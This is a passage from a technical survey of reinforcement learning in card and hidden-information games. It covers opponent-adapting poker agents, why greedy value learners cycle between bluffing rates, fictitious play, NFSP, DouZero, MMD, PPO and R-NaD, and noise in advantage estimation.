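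A network can adapt to an opponent without changing its weights if its input includes earlier hands against that opponent. During training, it plays against many different opponents and learns how to respond to different histories of play. The weights then contain a general method for adapting, which the network applies to the current opponent's earlier hands.

AlphaExploitem, the agent that Murgoci and colleagues built for Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, works this way. It uses transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One transformer summarises each earlier hand, including any cards the opponent showed, and another combines the summaries. Other parts of the network process the current hand. The agent trained by reinforcement learning against strong past versions of itself, a wider selection of older versions, and deliberately flawed players with habits such as raising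 constantly or calling almost everything.

Murgoci and colleagues then tested the same trained network with and without its record of earlier hands. The table gives the average winnings per hand against flawed players, some of which the agent had never met in training:

| Game and opponents | With earlier hands | Without earlier hands | Equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, met in training | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
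| Kuhn, new | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Leduc, met in training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

This is strong evidence that the agent adapts during play, since the weights and opponents are the same in both versions. Without the earlier hands, it does about as well as equilibrium play against new opponents. In Leduc, an agent trained without any history won a similar amount to the version with its history removed, about 0.5 per hand against the opponents from AlphaExploitem's training. This suggests that removing the history doesn't hurt the agent merely by giving the network an input it never saw in training.

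AlphaExploitem wins less than a perfect exploiter, which would average about 1.5 per hand against the Leduc players from training and 1.9 against the new ones. Almost all of the opponents followed fixed policies with large flaws. The exception was a Kuhn player that switched between betting aggressively and folding everything every 50 hands, regardless of what the agent did. The experiment therefore does not show how AlphaExploitem would do against someone who noticed that it was adapting and set a trap.

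*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) gives its network running statistics instead of complete hands, including how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation. In the first stage of training, the network learns to predict the opponent's next action while the agent follows an equilibrium policy. In the second, the network learns to imitate a mixture of equilibrium play and the best response to each training opponent, with more weight on the best response when the opponent is easier to exploit.

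StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play against 12 new opponents in Leduc. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from one player who raised far too often, and without that player the average falls to about 0.04. StratFormer did worst against a player who called slightly too often, finishing 0.171 big blinds per hand below equilibrium play. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folded. If so, StratFormer could forecast opponents' actions reasonably well and still keep bluffing when bluffs didn't work.

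The third test for a learned bluff, whether it depends on folds, is easier to run on agents like these because they don't have to be retrained against opponents who cannot fold. A researcher can keep the weights fixed, replace an opponent who folds often with one who never folds, and measure how quickly the bluffing rate falls. Winnings alone are not enough evidence, because an agent could also win more from a frequent caller by betting more of its good hands.

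Large language models can read earlier hands as text without special training in poker. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten of them play 900,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em in sessions of 100 hands. The models received a full record of the session, including both players' cards after every hand, and were told to depart from equilibrium play only to exploit an opponent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, while the smaller GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. These results reflect both general poker skill and adaptation. Replaying the same deals without the record would separate the two, as it did for AlphaExploitem.

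*Readable Minds* (2026) compares language-model agents with and without a memory file. Agents with a memory file changed their play about twice as much during a session as those without one. However, their play moved in the right direction in only 31 of 56 cases, given the type of opponent they had described. That is close to chance, so there is little evidence that they were reacting correctly.

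Part of the difficulty may be that language models draw conclusions too early. In *Poker Arena* (2026), the models review each hand and decide whether to rewrite a notebook of opponents' habits, leaving out specific cards and bet sizes as instructed. This keeps the notes short but discards the evidence needed to check them. *From Player to Master* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve how an agent keeps such notes. In one example, from Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, the agent cites just two hands to conclude that the opponent raises too much and that it should never fold to a raise.

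## Why greedy value learners do not settle on a bluffing rate

Most opponents in those experiments followed fixed policies, so an agent that found a good response could keep using it. In self-play the opponents learn too, and a good response may stop working once they react to it. Greedy learners, which always take the action they value most, may therefore bluff constantly, then stop, then start again, without settling on a rate.

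### The cycle in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to trace this exactly. Suppose the first player always checks, then calls any bet with a king and folds a jack. The second player bets every king and checks every queen. Only two choices remain. The second player bluffs a jack with probability b, and the first player calls a bet with a queen with probability q. As the solution of the game showed, bluffing beats checking only when q is below 1/3, and calling beats folding only when b is above 1/3. Over all six deals, the first player's average result in chips per hand is

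(3bq − b − q)/6,

and the second player wins whatever the first player loses. Two greedy learners that begin with no bluffs and no calls go through these stages:

| Stage | Second player with a jack | First player with a queen | First player's average result | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never bluffs | Never calls | 0 | Queens always fold, so the second player starts bluffing |
| 2 | Always bluffs | Never calls | −1/6 | Half of all bets against a queen are bluffs, so the first player starts calling |
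| 3 | Always bluffs | Always calls | +1/6 | Bluffs never work, so the second player stops |
| 4 | Never bluffs | Always calls | −1/6 | Every bet is a king, so the first player stops calling |

The fourth change returns the players to the first stage. Neither has made a mistake, because each change was the best response to what the opponent was doing at the time. A learner that averages its estimates over many hands reacts more slowly, which lengthens each stage but does not end the cycle. Changing the probabilities gradually does not necessarily help either. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) describes policies in Kuhn poker that circle around the equilibrium during self-play.

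So the result of the fourth test for a learned bluff would depend on when a researcher saved the second player. A copy from stage 2 would bluff with every jack, and a copy from stage 4 would never bluff.

Averaging the agent's behaviour over the cycle does not give the equilibrium rates. If all four stages last equally long, the second player bluffs with half of its jacks and the first player calls with half of its queens, but at equilibrium both rates are one third. An opponent who called with every queen would break even against this average, instead of losing 1/18 of a chip per hand as at equilibrium.

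### Equal values where mixing is needed

A greedy policy always takes the same action at a given information set, so it cannot bluff with a third of its jacks. Random exploration does not produce that rate, because it only adds occasional accidental bets or checks. If the second player must either always bluff or never bluff, never bluffing is safer. At worst it earns 1/18 of a chip less per hand than equilibrium play, while always bluffing can earn 2/9 less.

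Choosing at random between actions with equal estimates would not solve the problem. When the first player calls with a queen a third of the time, betting a jack and checking it are both worth exactly −1. An agent that chose between them with equal probability would bluff half the time, and its opponent could profit by always calling with a queen.

The tie occurs whenever a player mixes between actions at equilibrium, because if one action were worth more than another, the player would do better by always taking it. The second player's estimates for the jack therefore contain no information about the right bluffing rate, which depends on the first player's choice with a queen.

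Even very accurate estimates are therefore of little use near the equilibrium. If the first player calls with 32% of queens, betting a jack is worth −0.98, slightly better than checking. At 34%, betting is worth −1.01, slightly worse than checking. This increase of two percentage points changes a greedy agent's bluffing rate from 100% to zero.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, show that the problem remains even if players announce their policies as they play. The announcements let a player calculate the value of an action, which depends on how the opponent reached this point. But in the version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors doubles the stakes, every policy is a best response to the equilibrium mix, so a player who hears the opponent announce that mix can play rock every time and lose nothing. They also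 prove that an equilibrium of the game with announcements may correspond to a policy in the original game that is as exploitable as possible. A small reward for randomness removes the ties between best responses, and some of the methods in the next section rely on this.

Games with many hands have a similar problem, even though players may not need to randomise. In von Neumann's poker with a pot-sized bet, the second player should call with hands above 5/9. But every hand between 1/9 and 7/9 beats all the first player's bluffs and loses to all the strong bets, so calling and folding are equally good with any of these hands. Even exact values for these hands would give a learner no basis for setting its calling threshold at 5/9.

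### Averaging past play

One remedy is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, both players find a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies, not just to its latest policy, then add that response to their own average. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, although the latest policies may keep switching forever.

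In the Kuhn example, suppose both players begin with no bluffs and no calls, and that they check or fold when two actions are equally good. In each round they choose a rule for the jack or the queen, such as always bluffing, and play it for that round. The second player's average bluffing rate then swings around 1/3:

| Swing | Lowest average bluffing rate | Highest average bluffing rate |
|---|---|---|
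| 1 | 0.15 after 13 rounds | 0.45 after 20 rounds |
| 2 | 0.21 after 43 rounds | 0.40 after 57 rounds |
| 3 | 0.24 after 94 rounds | 0.38 after 114 rounds |
| 4 | 0.27 after 160 rounds | 0.37 after 185 rounds |

The second player still bluffs with either every jack or none. But each new round changes the average less as the record grows, and the opponent switches as soon as the average crosses 1/3. The swings in the average therefore shrink, although halving them takes roughly four times as many rounds.

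In 1959 the mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error in fictitious play always shrinks at a rate of about 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game in which each player has ten actions and the error shrinks only as fast as 1/∛t. An earlier counterexample depended on breaking ties between actions in an unhelpful way, but Wang's game has no ties after the first round.

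Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (November 2026) that there is no limit to how slowly fictitious play can converge. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the error after t rounds shrinks as t^(−1/k). They checked the proof with the program Lean. When k is 5, each player has 31 actions, and reducing the error tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many rounds. These games are artificial and do not show that poker is equally slow, but they do mean that Robinson's guarantee is little help in estimating how much training a particular game will need.

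Averaging policies is also easy to get wrong in a game with several decisions. Suppose a player has used two policies equally often with a weak hand. The first always bets the hand in both rounds. The second bets it only one time in ten in the first round and never in the second. Ten out of eleven hands that reach the second round come from the first policy, so the correct average bets 91% of the time in that round. A simple average of the two policies would bet only half the time.

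*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) derives a general formula for this weighting. With it, a program can average its policies one information set at a time, without listing every complete plan for the game, and still be guaranteed to converge. In a Kuhn poker simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, fictitious play stayed at an exploitability of about 0.33 for 2,000 iterations. The survey notes that the classical proof applies to players who choose complete plans in advance.

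Heinrich and colleagues also replaced the exact calculations with learning from sampled hands. Once the opponents' average policies are fixed, finding a best response is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. A program learns its own average policy by imitation, using examples of its past actions to estimate how often it took each one. The best responses can be imperfect, as long as their errors shrink over time.

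### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver turned this approach into neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) in 2016. Each agent has two neural networks. A value network estimates what each action is worth and supplies the best response, while a policy network gives the probabilities of the agent's average policy. Each network learns from its own memory. Training repeats these steps:

1. At the start of a hand, the agent chooses which network to follow. With a small probability η, called the anticipatory parameter, it plays greedily on the value network, with some random exploration. Otherwise it picks actions using the probabilities from the policy network.
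2. After each action, it stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in the value network's memory. When this memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.
3. If it is following the value network in this hand, it also stores the situation and the action in the policy network's memory.
4. It trains the value network by Q-learning, which moves the estimate for an action towards the reward plus the highest estimate in the next situation. An older copy of the network, which changes only occasionally, supplies that second estimate.
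5. It trains the policy network to predict the actions in its own memory.

The policy network's memory must represent the whole of training, so NFSP uses reservoir sampling rather than discarding the oldest entries. If the memory holds two million entries and the agent has produced ten million, the next entry has about a one in five chance of being stored. If it is stored, it replaces an old entry chosen at random. Every entry since the start of training then has the same chance of being in the memory.

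In Kuhn poker, the value network might still swing between bluffing with every jack and bluffing with none. If it has bet a third of its jacks over all of training, the policy network will learn to bet a jack a third of the time. NFSP can therefore produce a mixed policy from a learner that isn't designed to mix actions.

The anticipatory parameter sets how often agents play their greedy best responses instead of their average policies. If they followed their average policies in every hand, they could still learn best responses to each other, but they would never play them and so would have no examples to store in the policy network's memory. Occasional greedy hands provide those examples. They also shift each agent's play slightly towards its newest response, so the others learn to respond to where its average is heading. NFSP can therefore anticipate changes in an opponent's policy without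 an explicit opponent model. Earlier research on fictitious play had found that this kind of anticipation can make an equilibrium more stable.

### NFSP and DQN in poker

Heinrich and Silver first tested NFSP in Leduc hold'em, with η at 0.1. It reached an exploitability of 0.06, which exact fictitious play typically needs about 1,000 iterations to reach. Larger networks did better than smaller ones. Training diverged when the policy network's memory kept only recent entries. When η was 0.5, exploitability leveled off at a higher, and therefore worse, value.

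Heinrich and Silver compared NFSP with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values in the same way but plays greedily except when exploring. Setting η to 1 turns NFSP into DQN. The policy network then records the agent's average behaviour without influencing it, so they could measure both DQN's greedy policy and its average. They tried 12 combinations of settings and reported the best. The greedy policy was highly exploitable, and the average did not approach equilibrium either.

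The failure of DQN's average policy is more informative than that of its greedy policy, which was predictable. DQN also learned from a memory of past play, so it might have behaved like fictitious play. Heinrich and Silver attribute the failure to greedy agents generating very similar hands for long periods and visiting only a narrow range of situations. NFSP agents mostly follow a slowly changing average, which gives the networks steadier data. This explanation is plausible and fits the Kuhn cycle, where the average over equal stages was also wrong. But the evidence comes from one small game, and other settings might have given DQN a better average.

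A greedy learner can still bluff without settling on a bluffing rate. In later measurements, Začiragić and colleagues found that DQN agents bluff in Leduc hold'em.

Heinrich and Silver then trained NFSP on two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They gave it the raw cards and betting history, without any expert advice about which hands were similar. It played the top three programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with these results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand):

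| Opponent | NFSP's average result |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |

For comparison, expert players typically win 40 to 60 mbb/hand in high-stakes online games. NFSP lost to all three programs but performed about as well as the top half of the competition. This was a strong result in 2016 for an agent that learned from scratch. But in the larger games that Rudolph and colleagues later tested, tuned policy-gradient methods were usually less exploitable than NFSP.

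The hold'em results come from a version of NFSP that did not mix, but always took the action with the highest probability in the policy network. In test matches against SmooCT during training, this version lost about 20 mbb/hand, while the version that sampled from the full probabilities lost about 50. Mixing has no value against an opponent whose policy is fixed, because it only protects a player from opponents who adapt. Always taking the most probable action also removes rare actions that may be left over from early, weaker play. The results therefore show that NFSP learned strong play, but not that its mixing was useful.

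### A strong greedy player in Dou Dizhu

Greedy value learning has been very successful in Dou Dizhu, a game in which one player, the landlord, plays against two partners, the peasants. Players take turns playing one of 27,472 possible combinations of cards, and a single hand may allow hundreds of them.

In *DouZero*, Zha, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained a program of the same name entirely by self-play, with a separate network for each of the three seats. Each network estimates the value of every legal play, and the program chooses the play with the highest estimate, except for a random play 1% of the time during training. Training moves each estimate directly towards the final result of the game instead of using temporal differences. This is called Monte Carlo learning and is similar to setting λ to 1 in TD(λ).

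Zha and colleagues compared DouZero with other programs on 10,000 random deals, playing each deal twice with the sides swapped so that neither program benefited from better cards. DouZero won 58.6% of games against DeltaDou, a program about as good as top human players, 65.9% against a network of the same design that had learned from expert games, and 81% against a program based on DQN. It also ranked first among 344 programs on the competition site Botzone in October 2020. DouZero overtook DeltaDou within ten days of training on one server with four graphics processors, although DeltaDou had trained for more than two months and searched ahead during play.

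A program that cannot mix can therefore play a large hidden-information game extremely well. Several features of Dou Dizhu probably make mixing less important than in Kuhn poker. Players have many cards, so the deal already makes a fixed policy hard to predict, and opponents rarely face the same situation twice. Nobody can win by making a player with a stronger hand fold, because a player who passes keeps their cards and can play them later.

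The peasants also benefit from understanding each other. In one game that Zha and colleagues examined, a peasant had one card left and their partner had to choose what to lead. DouZero gave its highest values to low single cards, which the other peasant might beat and win the game. It valued a three at 0.971 and a four at 0.808, and the three was the better choice because the last card was no higher than a four. Randomising between such plays would only make it harder for the partners to cooperate.

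However, DouZero's results do not show that it is hard to exploit. The game is too large to calculate exploitability exactly, and exploitability is a less meaningful measure with three players. An opponent trained specifically against a fixed copy of DouZero might find weaknesses that the other programs missed.

The experiments also provide little evidence about bluffing. Before the cards are played, players bid to become the landlord and can misrepresent the strength of their hands. DouZero did not learn to bid by self-play. For tests that included bidding, Zha and colleagues trained a separate network to imitate human experts, and all the programs used it, so any bluff in the bidding would have come from the human examples.

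Zha and colleagues also tried a version of DouZero that used SARSA, a temporal-difference method that updates each estimate towards the value of the action the agent takes next. It learned slightly more slowly, though they ran the comparison only once. They suggest that temporal differences help little when the only reward comes at the end. PerfectDou, which learned by policy gradients, later beat DouZero at Dou Dizhu.

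### A controlled comparison in Big 2

DouZero competed against programs with different designs and amounts of training, so its wins cannot be attributed to greedy value learning alone. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compared several learning methods under more similar conditions. Big 2 is a four-player game in which each player starts with 13 cards and tries to be the first to get rid of them. Players must beat the previous combination with a higher one or pass. The winner gains a point for every card the others have left, and each loser loses a point for every card in their own hand.

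Patwa trained four agents. Three were value learners, which used Monte Carlo learning, SARSA and Q-learning. The fourth used PPO, a policy-gradient method that adjusts action probabilities directly. All four received the same information about the game and encoded the cards the same way. Each trained on 320,000 games of self-play, which took 7 to 13 hours on a laptop.

Each trained agent then played 1,000 games against three copies of each of three simple opponents. One chose legal plays at random, one always made the weakest play it could, and the third, which was stronger, followed rules for saving useful combinations. The value learners played greedily in these tests, while PPO chose actions using its learned probabilities. A player as good as its three opponents would win 25% of games.

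| Agent | Wins against random play | Wins against weakest-play rule | Wins against stronger rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 85.4% | 58.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a reward for randomness | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Monte Carlo | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| SARSA | 81.0% | 44.2% | 30.6% |
| Q-learning | 79.2% | 49.8% | 27.3% |

PPO did best against every opponent. Among the value learners, Monte Carlo did best against the two rule-based opponents, which is consistent with Zha and colleagues' preference for it in Dou Dizhu. Q-learning won slightly more than a quarter of its games against the stronger of the two but lost an average of 0.8 points per game.

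More frequent updates could explain much of PPO's lead over the value learners. PPO went through each batch of 64 games four times, updating its network after every 256 decisions, while the value learners updated once per batch. A typical game has dozens of decisions, so PPO made many times more updates. Patwa also trained most agents only once. Chance in the 1,000 test games alone gives each win rate a standard error of up to about 1.6 percentage points, and win rates could vary more between training runs.

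In the study, PPO became steadily more predictable without a reward for randomness, often giving one action a probability above 90%, even on the first play. A moderate reward raised its win rate against the stronger rules from 37.1% to 43.5%. Doubling that reward lowered the win rate to 39.7%, perhaps because the agent then made too many poor plays.

Patwa suggests that randomness helped the agent explore during training and also made it less predictable. Only the exploration can explain these results, because the test opponents followed fixed policies and did not learn from the agent's behaviour. Against such opponents, the best deterministic policy always does at least as well as any mixed policy. The agent probably learned better play because it had tried a wider range of actions.

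Patwa also compared training opponents, using PPO with the moderate reward for randomness. Self-play against the current policy led to a 43.5% win rate against the stronger rules. Including saved copies from earlier in training reduced this to 40.6%, and training only against the stronger rules reduced it to 37.8%. The Monte Carlo learner also did best with current-policy self-play. The lower score with saved copies does not contradict the reasoning behind fictitious play, in which averaging past play is meant to reduce exploitability. Win rates against three fixed opponents do not measure exploitability. In a short training run, games against old copies may also waste time on mistakes that the agent no longer makes.

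The Big 2 results therefore neither contradict NFSP nor show that greedy agents fail because they cannot mix. A better test would freeze each trained agent and train a new opponent against it. If the greedy agents lost much more than PPO to these opponents, predictability would be a likely cause. Playing the trained PPO agent greedily in the same test would help separate the value of mixing from the quality of what the agent had learned.

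## Learning randomised play directly

NFSP gets its mixed policy from a record of its own past play. Other methods learn the probability of each action directly, without such a record. Researchers usually judge them against counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a game-theory algorithm that Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007.

For every action at every information set, CFR keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more the player would have won by always taking that action there than by following its policy. In the next round of self-play, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If betting a jack has a regret of 2 and checking has a regret of 4, the player bets a jack a third of the time. CFR weights each result by how likely the deal and the opponent's choices were to lead to that situation, which is the "counterfactual" part. The latest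 policy may keep changing, but in two-player zero-sum games the average policy approaches equilibrium, generally faster than in fictitious play. A variant of CFR allowed Cepheus to essentially solve two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Libratus, which combined CFR with search during play, beat professionals at the version without fixed bet sizes in 2017. *Learning to Play* describes another Libratus module, which worked out policies for bets missing from its first, simplified version of the game.

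CFR is difficult to combine with neural networks. Rudolph and colleagues explain that the most direct approach learns from sampled games and has to reweight each result by how likely it was, which makes the training data very noisy in long games. CFR is also hard to use in games such as Dou Dizhu, where players have so many possible hands and plays that a program cannot expand the game tree from each position.

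### A penalty that stops the cycle

A policy-gradient method trains a network that outputs a probability for each legal action. Training raises the probabilities of actions that did better than expected and lowers the others. Such a network can bluff with a jack a third of the time, which a greedy value learner cannot do. However, ordinary policy-gradient training may circle the equilibrium or move away from it.

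Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a remedy called magnetic mirror descent (MMD). At each information set, the new policy is the one that maximises

Σ π(a)qₜ(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

The first part is the expected value of the new policy π, where qₜ(a) is the current value of action a. The second is a penalty for distance from a reference policy ρ, which Sokota and colleagues call the magnet. The third is a penalty for distance from the last policy, πₜ. The temperature α controls the strength of the pull towards the reference, and the step size η controls how far the policy can move in one update. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

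KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/ρ(a)).

It is zero when the policies are the same. The reference is usually uniform random play, and the second penalty then has the same effect as a reward for randomness.

With two actions and a uniform reference, the update is simple. Let L be the log-odds of betting a jack, ln(b/(1 − b)), and let G be the value of betting minus the value of checking. Then

new L = (L + ηG)/(1 + αη).

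Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker bluffs with a jack half the time and the first player never calls with a queen. Betting a jack is then worth half a chip more than checking it. With α and η both at 0.1, one update raises the bluffing rate from 50% to 51.2%, whereas a greedy learner would raise it to 100%.

The update stops changing the policy when L = G/α. In the simplified Kuhn game where the first player always checks, betting a jack is worth (1 − 3q)/2 more than checking it, and calling with a queen is worth (3b − 1)/(1 + b) more than folding. The penalised fixed point therefore satisfies

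ln(b/(1 − b)) = (1 − 3q)/(2α) and ln(q/(1 − q)) = (3b − 1)/(α(1 + b)).

At a temperature of 0.1, the second player's bluffing rate is b = 0.313 and the first player's calling rate is q = 0.386, compared with 1/3 each at equilibrium. The penalty pulls both rates up towards the reference policy's 50%, so bluffing and calling must each pay slightly less than the alternative to balance that pull. Bluffing is a little worse than checking because the first player calls slightly too often, and calling is a little worse than folding because the second player bluffs slightly too rarely.

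Lower temperatures bring the solution closer to equilibrium:

| Temperature α | Bluffing rate b | Calling rate q | Exploitability in chips per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.0006 |

These figures cover only the two choices in the simplified game. In that game, the four stages of the greedy cycle have exploitabilities between 0.083 and 0.167, so play at even the highest temperature in the table is much less exploitable.

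The penalty also changes the players' path. With α and η at 0.1 and exact action values, the two rates circle the fixed point about once every 150 updates, and each circuit cuts their distance from it to about a quarter. If α is zero, a circuit takes about as long but increases their distance from equilibrium by 14%. A very low temperature is therefore not always best, because the weaker penalty brings the players to the fixed point more slowly and requires smaller steps.

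Sokota and colleagues proved that MMD approaches its penalised solution exponentially fast in two-player zero-sum games where both players choose once, at the same time. Their proof also covers card games if the algorithm works with complete plans for the game. The simpler version, which updates each information set separately as in the Kuhn example, converged in their experiments. In small games including Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, MMD was the first standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to be competitive with CFR in self-play.

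A high temperature makes it harder to identify a learned bluff. If the first player called with every queen, the second player would lose one chip more by betting a jack than by checking it. At a temperature of 0.1, the second player would almost never bet the jack, but at a temperature of 1 it would still bet 27% of its jacks because the penalty favours random play. These bets would continue after training ended, so turning off exploration would not remove them. Only a test against opponents who never fold would show that they are not bluffs.

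### PPO and R-NaD

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the most common policy-gradient method, and researchers developed it for tasks with a single learner. The agent plays a batch of games, and PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average at that point. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To limit the size of the update, it stops rewarding a change once the new probability differs from the old one by more than a set proportion. Most versions also reward randomness in the policy.

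Rudolph and colleagues point out that these parts of PPO do the same jobs as the three terms in MMD, which are to increase expected value, pull the policy towards random play and keep it close to the last policy. PPO had a poor reputation in games with hidden information, which they suspected was partly due to its settings. MMD had worked well with a much larger reward for randomness than researchers normally use with a single learner, so earlier comparisons may have tested PPO with too small a reward.

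A fixed reference policy leaves some error at any temperature above zero. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) deals with this by moving the reference. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) used it to train DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. R-NaD repeats three steps:

1. It changes the rewards. A player pays a charge for taking an action more often than the reference policy does, and the opponent receives the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum.
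2. The players learn in this modified game until their policies settle.
3. The settled policies become the new reference.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails and the first wins if the choices match. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. Both reference policies start by choosing heads 99.9% of the time. With a penalty strength of 0.2, the first player chooses heads 89.6% of the time after the first round and the second player 26.3%. Continuing from these policies gives 47% and 39% after the second round, then 48% and 50% after the third. The penalty is equally strong in each round, but it pulls the players less far from equilibrium as the reference policies get closer to it.

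DeepNash learned Stratego entirely from self-play and did not search ahead. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on the games site Gravon, enough for third place in the site's rankings. Its network gave every legal move some probability, even terrible ones, so Perolat and colleagues had to remove very unlikely moves during the later stages of training and in play. Neural networks that learn probabilities commonly leave some probability on bad moves, which in poker could produce occasional weak bets that look like bluffs.

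*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) notes that R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while MMD with a fixed reference is only guaranteed to reach the penalised solution. In practice, researchers often weaken the penalty during training by lowering MMD's temperature. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) found a problem with this when most actions are bad. The penalty pushes the policy towards the bad actions early on, and by the time it is weak enough for the policy to avoid them, it may also be too weak to make the policy mix among the good ones.

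Maidment and colleagues use a slowly moving average of the network's own weights as the reference. As the agent stops taking bad actions, the reference gradually gives them less probability, so the penalty can remain strong. In Kuhn poker, PPO with this reference had lower exploitability than PPO with a uniform one. It also did better when they added an option to forfeit the hand, which a player should never take. The average was usually less exploitable than the latest policy. In this respect the method resembles fictitious play, although it averages network weights instead of actions.

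### Seven algorithms and 7,000 training runs

Rudolph and colleagues tested whether ordinary policy gradients were as good as methods designed for games with hidden information. Their study, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, compared seven algorithms:

| Approach | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Standard policy gradients | PPO, PPG and MMD |
| Policy gradients with changed rewards | R-NaD |
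| Fictitious play | NFSP |
| Best responses to an equilibrium mixture of earlier policies | PSRO |
| CFR with neural networks | ESCHER |

PPG is a variant of PPO that does part of its critic training in a separate phase.

Previous comparisons had mostly used either exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc hold'em or head-to-head results between programs in large ones. Success in a tiny game depends on getting a few decisions almost exactly right, and head-to-head results can be misleading if one program beats another the way rock beats scissors. Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in five games with about 6 to 27 million information sets each, compared with 936 in Leduc hold'em.

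One game was liar's dice, with two five-sided dice for each player. The others were versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex, played on three-by-three boards, in which players cannot see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell learns that it is taken and either chooses again or loses the turn, depending on the version.

For each combination of game and algorithm, the researchers tried 50 configurations, training each three times. They then ran the best five configurations ten more times with new random starting weights, so that the result would not depend on a lucky run during tuning. The 7,000 runs, of 10 million steps each, took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

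The three standard policy-gradient methods, PPO, PPG and MMD, did best overall, and about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but were usually more exploitable. PSRO sometimes found an equilibrium in one version of Hex but did poorly in most other games, and ESCHER was uncompetitive throughout. When the trained agents played each other, PPO, PPG and MMD also matched or beat the rest.

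Rudolph and colleagues emphasise that they have not proved policy gradients superior in general. Four of their five games are similar to one another, and they tested only one version of each older approach, although dozens exist. NFSP and the others might also have done better with settings far from the defaults, or with more training. In preliminary experiments, every algorithm's exploitability was still falling after 10 million steps.

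Although the researchers tuned all seven algorithms to the same extent, the starting settings may also have given policy gradients some advantage. The default reward for randomness in PPO, PPG and MMD came from earlier work in which Sokota and colleagues had found it effective in two of the five games. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) adds that these games require little exploration, since even random play reaches the important decisions.

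None of the five games is poker, and only liar's dice has a private deal like a card game's. The study is therefore good evidence that a well-tuned standard method can learn mixed policies with low exploitability, but weaker evidence about which method would be best for hold'em. Plain policy-gradient self-play also worked well in a much larger game, Generals.io, an online strategy game with a partly hidden map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used it to train an agent for a week on four graphics processors, and the agent then beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

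### Noise from later actions

Temporal-difference learning still has an important role in policy-gradient methods. PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to predict results, and uses its predictions to estimate each action's advantage. After every step, it calculates a temporal-difference error,

δ = r + V(next situation) − V(current situation),

where r is the reward and V is the critic's prediction. The advantage is the sum of this error and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ per step, as in TD(λ). This calculation is called generalised advantage estimation.

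Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, show that the advantage estimate stays noisy in games where good players randomise, even with a perfect critic. In their example, matching pennies, the first player chooses heads, and the second player, who cannot see this, chooses heads or tails with equal probability. The first player's choice has an advantage of zero, but with λ at 1, the estimate is +1 when the second player chooses heads and −1 when they choose tails. Training therefore pushes the first player strongly towards or away from heads because of the second player's later random choice.

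This noise never goes away at a mixed equilibrium, whereas in a game of perfect information such as chess it mostly fades during training, because a good player can settle on the best move.

The same thing happens when a player bluffs in Kuhn poker. Suppose both players use their equilibrium rates, and the second player bets a jack against a queen. The bet wins one chip two times in three and loses two chips otherwise, for an average of zero. Checking would lose one chip. Since the player bets a third of the time, the average value of this situation is −2/3, so the bet has a true advantage of 2/3. With a perfect critic that knows both cards and λ at 1, the ordinary estimate is +5/3 after a fold and −4/3 after a call. The agent is therefore trained to bluff more after a fold and less after a call, although the bet and the cards are the same in both hands.

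Fan and Farina's solution is to average over the later actions. Their critic estimates a value Q for each action in a situation, and they calculate the temporal-difference error as

δ⁺ = r + Σ π(a′)Q(next situation, a′) − Q(current situation, a).

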